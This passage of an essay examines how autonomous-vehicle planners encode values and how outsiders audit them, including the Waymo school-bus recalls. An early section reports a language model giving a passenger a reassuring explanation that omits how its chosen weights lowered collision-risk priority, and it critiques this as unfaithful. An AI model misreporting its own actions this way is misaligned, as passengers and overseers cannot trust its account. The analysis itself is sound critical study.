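A language model can turn a passenger's words into weights without surveys or recordings. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora (2026) connected GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to a planner whose cost function has six adjustable weights for deviation from a target speed, acceleration, steering rate, steering angle, deviation from the lane centre, and collision risk.

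The prompt describes each weight and gives a few rules of thumb, such as lowering the acceleration penalty when the car needs to speed up quickly. After an instruction, the language model responds in four steps. It restates the intended behaviour in a paragraph, gives every weight as a whole number from 0 to 10, sets the target speed, and explains the changes in everyday language without mentioning weights. The passenger sees only that explanation and can confirm or correct it. The software then calculates

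weight = expert's normal value × whole number / average of the six whole numbers

The paper's text gives the scale as 1 to 10, but the published prompt does not rule out a weight of 0 for collision risk. A weight of 0 removes a term altogether, though a separate, fixed penalty still applies when the estimated probability of a collision exceeds 5%.

The researchers tried several instructions in a simulated merge into slow traffic. The table gives three of the six whole numbers and the measured motion.

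| Instruction | Speed | Acceleration | Collision risk | Average acceleration (m/s²) | Average steering rate (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm feeling dizzy." | 5 | 7 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| "I'm feeling better now, you can drive normally." | 7 | 5 | 5 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| "I am running late." | 7 | 3 | 6 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| "We are very late, please be quick." | 9 | 2 | 5 | 0.28 | 0.85 |

The whole numbers mostly change in sensible directions, but the car's motion doesn't always match. On average, the car accelerated harder and steered faster while the passenger was dizzy than after she said she felt better. "Be conservative" produced the lowest average speed but the same average acceleration as "please be quick". These figures contradict the claim by Martinez-Baselga and colleagues that requests for comfort led to lower acceleration and steering rates. The differences are small and come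 from a single merging scene, where the surrounding traffic limited what the car could do.

### Checking the explanation against the weights

The explanation given to the dizzy passenger promised gentler turns and no sudden acceleration or braking, but did not mention that smoothness now counted 40% more relative to collision risk than the experts had intended. A passenger who approved the change therefore unknowingly approved a car slightly less likely to brake for a small risk.

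The same language model generates the weights and the explanation, and nothing in the system checks that the two match. The passenger's approval shows only that the explanation sounds right. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations may be unfaithful and say they do not solve this problem. They rely on passengers to complain if the car does not drive as they expected.

In a second scene, the car had to let an uncooperative vehicle pass before merging from a ramp. The language model generated one set of weights from a description that said the car had already merged and that "no immediate collision risk is present". When the researchers applied these weights from the start, the car crashed in the simulation, despite the fixed penalty. The collision-risk weight matched the experts' normal value, but the language model had raised the speed weight by 40% and cut the acceleration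 penalty by 40%, so an inspector who checked only the collision-risk weight would have found nothing wrong. The request "I am running super late, be super fast" produced the same ratios between speed, acceleration and collision risk, with a target speed of 15 m/s instead of 10. The explanation for that request said the car would still pay attention to safety.

When the researchers used a cautious description before the merge and this one only afterwards, the car merged safely. Switching descriptions this way requires a reliable way to detect which one is currently true. A better language model might choose better weights, but it would still need a check that doesn't depend on its own account. For example, the software could simulate the current scene with the old and new weights before asking the passenger. It could then report the measured change in acceleration, steering and collision probability,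 and reject a "smoother" setting that made the ride rougher.

### Waiting behind a cyclist

*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) keeps the planner's weights unchanged until someone has a reason to object. Its supervisor scores the car's behaviour from 0 to 1 separately for a policymaker, a cyclist and the driver. If any score falls below 0.7, the planner must search for a new trajectory.

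In a simulation by Suryana and colleagues, a car comes up behind a slow cyclist on a narrow road and can overtake only by using the oncoming lane. The policymaker wants the car to stay in its own lane. The cyclist objects if the car is within 8 m for more than five seconds in total, and the driver objects if the car is within 12 m of the cyclist for more than ten seconds. The researchers based these limits on studies of cyclists and drivers. Without the supervisor, the car followed the cyclist in a stop-and-go pattern and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With the supervisor, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds, and the planner could then reduce the penalty for entering the oncoming lane. The car overtook the cyclist and reached its goal in 18 seconds in total.

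Beyond each limit, the score falls as e^(−0.2x), where x is the number of metres or seconds past it. The score therefore drops to 0.7 after about 1.8 seconds of extra waiting or 1.8 m across the centre line. Using the same coefficient of 0.2 for both penalises an extra second of waiting as much as an extra metre into the oncoming lane, which no study of cyclists or drivers could justify.

The cyclist's 8 m limit also seems to suit following better than passing. A car passing at 2 m gets a score of 0.30 for her safety, so almost any overtaking on a narrow road would count as a reason to replan. This score corrects what is presumably a sign error in the printed formula, which gives values above 1 when the car comes too close. Suryana and colleagues say the trigger doesn't resolve conflicts between values, and that a threshold doesn't capture how a driver decides when it is safe to pass with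 oncoming traffic. The scores do record whose reason prompted the manoeuvre.

### A learned judge, and scenes nobody has rated

In *DriveReward*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about a billion parameters to judge trajectories from a front-camera image. Its judgements can serve as a reward where the detailed maps and object positions needed for a rule-based score are missing. Most of its training labels come from the rules behind the PDMS driving score. A larger language model, Qwen3.5, supplied the legality labels: 0 for running a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line and 1 otherwise. The trained model matched the legality labels 97.6% of the time but was right about collisions only 80.6% of the time. The legality figure measures agreement with Qwen3.5, not with courts or human raters. The legality labels also give the same 0.5 to a driver who crosses a solid line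 carelessly and one who crosses it to get round an obstacle.

Training a planner on the judge's predicted PDMS raised its driving score on Bench2Drive, a simulated benchmark, from 40.2 to 51.4, but lowered its comfort score from 42.9 to 19.2. The rule-based PDMS raised the driving score further, to 55.0, and cut comfort to 14.8. The judge had learned from those rules, so it passed their weak treatment of comfort on to the planner.

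Driving datasets consist mostly of safe, ordinary scenes, so Chen and colleagues added artificial examples of bad driving. The reward-repair method gets such examples from a flawed planner, and the Reasonable Crowd staged them in simulation. All three are reasonable responses to the objection that preferences from ordinary traffic may not carry over to emergencies, but they cover only failures that a person or planner has produced. Helou and colleagues also say that viewers find comfort and speed hard to judge in simulated videos, and that their videos did not always show clearly whether a collision had happened. For collisions with people, a fixed priority like the one in their rulebook is safer than a learned preference, because it doesn't depend on how many such collisions the annotators saw.

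## Audits of deployed vehicles

Companies rarely publish the control parameters in their cars. To check whether a car's driving is consistent with a value commitment, outsiders have to infer the parameters from how it drives or get the company to share its records.

### What a following distance reveals

Suppose an observer on a motorway bridge films automated cars travelling at 20 m/s, each 40.4 m behind the car in front, and knows that they keep exactly the RSS distance. That gap fits a response time of 0.5 s with planned braking of 4 m/s², but it fits a response time of 1 s with planned braking of about 5.45 m/s² equally well. She therefore can't tell from a single observed gap whether a car reacts quickly and brakes gently or reacts slowly and brakes hard.

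Filming at other speeds separates those two settings, A and B in the table, but it doesn't separate A from C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | 0.5 s | 1 s | 0.42 s |
| Acceleration while responding | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 2.4 m/s² |
| Own planned braking | 4 m/s² | 5.45 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| Front car's hardest braking | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 4.8 m/s² |
| Gap at 10 m/s | 14.1 m | 18.0 m | 14.1 m |
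| Gap at 20 m/s | 40.4 m | 40.4 m | 40.4 m |
| Gap at 30 m/s | 79.1 m | 68.7 m | 79.1 m |

When both cars travel at the same speed v, the RSS formula becomes

d = (1/(2b_min) − 1/(2b_max)) v² + ρ(1 + a_accel/b_min) v + ½ a_accel ρ² (1 + a_accel/b_min)

However many speeds the observer films, she learns only three numbers (the coefficient of v², the coefficient of v and the constant), which are too few to determine the four unknown settings that produced them. The difference between A and C matters because, if the car in front braked at 8 m/s², a car with setting A would stop in time by braking as planned, and a car with setting C would not. To tell them apart, she has to film moments when the two cars' speeds differ. If the follower is travelling at 20 m/s and the leader at 15 m/s, A requires a gap of 51 m and C requires 59 m.

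A real car's control parameters are hard to infer from its driving, because the car may keep more than its minimum distance and a learned planner may have no parameter for following distance. Researchers have had more success with simpler systems such as adaptive cruise control. In *Are Commercially Implemented Adaptive Cruise Control Systems String Stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2020) drove seven 2018 car models with adaptive cruise control behind other cars for more than 1,200 miles, then fitted a mathematical model to each one's response. All seven fitted models amplified the speed changes of the car ahead, so a small slowdown would grow as it passed down a line of such cars. The fitted parameters describe the cars' behaviour and may not match anything in the makers' software, but they were enough to reveal a fault that affects other drivers.

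An auditor often doesn't need to see a car's settings. If a value commitment is specific enough, anyone with a camera can film the car and check whether its behavior meets the commitment. The settings matter when the auditor wants to know why the car did something, or what it will do in a situation nobody has filmed.

### Waymo and the stopped school bus

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car approached such a bus in Atlanta from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and continued down the road past the stop arm.

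NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report of one incident. It had no others on file, but Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency judged it very likely that there had been more.

Regulators can demand information that a bystander's video doesn't show. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo on 3 December, asked for the criteria by which the software or a remote assistant decides that a car may pass a stopped school bus. It also asked for every related design change since March 2020, the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, and video of each incident synchronised with the car's planned path and the paths it had predicted for other road users. Failing to answer could cost Waymo up to $27,874 per violation per day.

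Waymo filed recall 25E084 a week later, covering 3,067 vehicles, and gave a cause. Its engineers had designed the cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. If the software determined that a car waiting at a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, the car could drive on to clear the road. The feature had existed for some time without causing trouble until a software release on 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. The software then began to misclassify waiting cars as blocking someone.

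At the stopped bus, the commitment to stay put for the children therefore conflicted with the commitment to keep out of the bus's way. Nobody had given the first a secure priority over the second. The omission had no effect as long as the software didn't classify the car as blocking a waiting bus, and an audit of the cars' driving in July would probably have found nothing wrong. A change to the prediction software exposed the omission, and the engineers responsible for that software may not have thought they were touching the rules on school buses. Waymo's remedy was to stop the car from putting the priority vehicle's progress above remaining stationary. That is sounder than correcting the prediction alone, since a later release may again wrongly predict what a bus driver intends to do.

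Waymo installed the update in stages between 5 and 17 November 2025, before it filed the recall. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas* reported that the Austin school district had counted five incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated its software, and another on 1 December. The November incidents could have involved cars that did not yet have the update, but by December every affected car had it. Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo declined and said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient.

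### What "most incidents came after the fix" means

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened RQ26006, a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, which examines whether a remedy worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six more. In one of the Austin violations, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

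Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which quotes NHTSA's document. The post also reports that NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential.

Both statements can be true. Waymo's cars ran the faulty release widely for about two months, whereas the period after the update included perhaps eight months of school. If the number of cars stayed the same and the incident rate fell by half, two-thirds of the incidents would still have happened after the update. The fact that most of them did therefore shows that the update didn't end the behaviour, but not that it had no effect. The absence of citations is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a citation requires a camera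 or a witness and someone who decides to issue it, and schools are closed for much of the summer.

The number of stopped buses that Waymo's cars encountered before and after the update, and the number they passed, would settle the matter. NHTSA asked for the information needed to calculate these numbers, but the public figures cover only incidents, and they don't all count the same thing. For example, Waymo's recall report listed 12 citations between September and November 2025, while the Austin figure is for violations.

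### Perception, priorities or a remote assistant

Footage from outside a car rarely shows which part of the software failed, because different faults can produce the same manoeuvre. The video that NHTSA requested could show this. If the software predicted that the bus would pull away while its stop arm was still out, prediction was at fault. If the software correctly identified the bus as stopped and loading but still planned a path past it, the planner's priorities were wrong.

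One incident after the update had yet another cause. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on the morning of 12 January. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus, one of them following the Waymo.

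The assistant made the mistake, but Waymo had decided that one person's answer was enough to let the car proceed. This is an action threshold like those in the Tempe and Cruise crashes. Passing a loading bus is far worse than waiting another half minute, so a single "no" from someone looking at a screen justifies driving on only if such answers are almost never wrong. The design could have required a second opinion or made the car wait until the bus moved off. An auditor who knew only about the September fault would have tested whether the car still gave way to priority vehicles and missed its reliance on a single answer.

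For most of the later school-bus incidents, the public record doesn't show whether perception, planning or a remote assistant was responsible. One stated purpose of the recall query is to find out.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) explains the cause of a failure more clearly than most recall reports do. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The failure was in the car's response to the hazard, much as it was in Tempe, where Uber's software planned a gradual slowdown. Slowing is a reasonable response to a puddle, but a car that enters deep water slowly can still lose control. Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars away from places and weather where fast roads might flood.

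The cause is less clear in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in July. In April, Waymo cars had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. On one day in May, seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. Waymo wrote that the cars had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone. This wording leaves open whether the failure was one of values, perception or both. The update addressed both by improving recognition of construction zones, ranking them higher relative to other hazards, and making the car slow down when it might be in one.

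All the affected cars had the update by 29 June, but the problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. California's motor-vehicle department banned Waymo from the state's freeways because it considered the company's driverless operations there an imminent hazard, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall that appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November, it was still working on a software fix, and staying off freeways was the only protection in place. This restriction keeps construction workers safe from the cars whatever caused the incidents, so its success won't show whether Waymo has found the cause.

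Waymo filed a second recall the same day, over how its cars respond to police officers and others directing traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer from view. Waymo had completed the update for this recall on 6 November. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. If so, the obstruction explains why the car lost sight of the officer but not why it moved. A careful driver told to wait by an officer doesn't set off just because a lorry blocks the view. The car needed to retain the instruction and keep following it, just as Uber's software needed to retain where the woman in Tempe had been a moment earlier.

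### Tesla's traffic violations and speed profiles

NHTSA opened a comparable investigation into Tesla in October 2025, covering about 2.9 million cars with its Full Self-Driving software. The agency had 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. The reports described cars running red lights and entering lanes for oncoming traffic.

These reports are harder to interpret than the ones about Waymo because a Tesla driver is supposed to supervise. The driver may have pressed the accelerator, or prevented other violations that nobody will report. The number of complaints also depends on how willing owners are to file them. To infer anything about the software's settings, investigators need the car's log of who was controlling it and when.

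Tesla does let drivers adjust one group of parameters, by choosing a named speed profile instead of setting numbers. The profiles range from "Sloth" to "Mad Max", and the faster ones also change lanes more readily. Tesla introduced "Mad Max" the same month the investigation opened, and NHTSA asked the company about the profile.

Outside auditors can get around part of the inverse problem by driving one route repeatedly and changing only the car's driving profile. If the car settles at 50 km/h with one profile and 60 km/h with another on a road with a 50 km/h limit, someone chose to let a customer's preference override the speed limit. Better sensors wouldn't remove the difference, because both runs use the same sensors. Tesla had earlier made a similar choice when it let drivers decide whether their cars would roll through stop signs. The comparison would have to cover many runs because traffic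 varies, and it can't detect a fault that all the profiles share.

### Crossing the road in front of a robotaxi

Journalists can test a commitment by putting themselves in a situation it covers. At the end of 2024, the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler filmed himself trying to cross at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco and reported that Waymo cars repeatedly drove past without yielding.

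Testing whether a car yields to pedestrians gives direct evidence about a commitment that crash statistics hardly measure, since a car can fail to yield to a pedestrian waiting on the kerb without hitting anyone. Anyone can repeat the test without access to the software.

A small number of crossings leaves the failure rate very uncertain. If cars failed to yield in six out of ten attempts (a hypothetical result), the 95% confidence interval for the true rate at that crosswalk would be about 26% to 88%. The rate might also be quite different at a crosswalk with better sightlines, or for a pedestrian who steps out more decisively. Without a count of how often human drivers failed to yield at the same spot, readers can't tell whether the automated cars yielded less often than human drivers or had learned to behave like them.

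A more systematic version could help find the rule behind the behaviour. Testers on a closed track could look for the time margin at which a car switches from yielding to driving on, like the one in Autoware's crosswalk module, by using a dummy and varying only when it starts to move. If they know that the switch lies between zero and eight seconds, and each run halves the remaining range, five runs narrow it to a quarter of a second. They could then repeat the test with a child-sized dummy to see whether the threshold changes. Nobody should try this on a real street by stepping in front of a car, and the switch would be less sharp there because the car's response also depends on other traffic and on how the pedestrian is standing.

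Cameras on school buses in Austin work as a kind of permanent crosswalk test. The NTSB notes that the bus in the January incident had cameras that photograph vehicles passing while the stop arm is out. Such cameras operate whenever the commitment to stop for a school bus applies, whether or not there is a crash, and they record human drivers as well. Few other commitments have an equivalent, and no camera switches on, for example, when a car passes a cyclist too closely.

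### Measuring gaps in recorded traffic

Researchers can extract thousands of gaps from drone footage, roadside sensors or recordings that the companies publish, and check each one against a rule. This gives them a larger sample than a staged test would. But the result depends heavily on the parameters the auditor chooses.

An automated car that follows another at 20 m/s with a gap of 36 m complies with RSS under the parameter values fitted to German motorway traffic but violates it under Intel's starting values. Depending on which values it used, a study could correctly report that this car was always or never at an unsafe distance. An RSS compliance figure means little unless the study states its parameter values and shows how changing them affects the figure.

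Measurement errors can also make a compliant car appear to violate its minimum gap. With setting A, overestimating the rear car's speed by 0.5 m/s raises the required gap by 2.9 m, which can be enough to misclassify a car that keeps close to its minimum. The safest conclusions come from comparisons in which the errors affect both sides equally, such as those between automated and human-driven cars filmed by the same drone on the same stretch of road.

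Recordings from the companies themselves are also limited by how the companies select them. Waymo's public motion dataset contains more than 100,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, which Waymo chose because road users interact in them. Researchers can use these scenes to study how a car responds when somebody cuts in, but not to measure how often Waymo's cars follow too closely, because ordinary driving is underrepresented.

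An auditor who finds a short gap must also look at how it arose. Under RSS, a car isn't at fault for a gap that another driver has just cut into, as long as the car then makes the proper response. A count of short gaps doesn't distinguish this car from a tailgater, so the recording has to be long enough to show what each car did next.

### Fleet crash rates

Companies prefer to report crash statistics. Rivers quotes Waymo's claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. In its December 2025 statement announcing the school-bus recall, Waymo also said it had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025).

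These figures are relevant to the broadest commitment, that automated cars should hurt fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million driverless miles, enough for meaningful comparisons of injury crashes. That was not true when Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues dismissed test driving as a way to prove safety. A large reduction in pedestrian injuries matters a good deal for the safety of children near roads, probably more than a few dozen illegal passes.

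The crash rate would look almost the same whether or not the cars stopped for school buses. Waymo reported no collisions from the behaviour behind the 2025 recall, so none of those incidents appears in its crash figures. Even if each illegal pass had carried a 1% chance of hitting a child, an unacceptably high risk, there would have been a 78% chance that the 25 violations recorded in Austin and Atlanta caused no collisions. One collision would barely change an average over 200 million miles.

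Other people's caution can also keep the crash rate down. A child who sees that the car isn't stopping may wait, and a construction worker may jump out of the way. In an incident Rivers describes, which would not show up in crash statistics, a Waymo car tried to overtake police vehicles that were deliberately slowing freeway traffic, and moved onto the shoulder until the police blocked that as well.

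Investigators can't tell from a crash count whether a car was driving carefully. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records one crash and one injury, in Santa Monica in January. To judge whether the car kept a commitment to take care near schools, investigators need to know how fast it approached, what its sensors could detect and whether a careful driver would already have slowed down. A fleet could have very few such crashes and still routinely drive past schools too fast.

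Comparison with human drivers can also lower the standard without anyone saying so. Before deciding on the school-bus recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people illegally pass stopped buses. Five human drivers did so on the January morning in Austin. A car that passed stopped buses half as often as those drivers would improve on them, but it would still break the law, which has no exception for better-than-average drivers.

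The useful figure for a specific commitment is its failure rate, the number of failures divided by the number of times the commitment applied. To show with 95% confidence that its cars pass fewer than one stopped school bus in a thousand, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters in a row without a failure. NHTSA requested the number of encounters per car, which is needed to calculate the failure rate.
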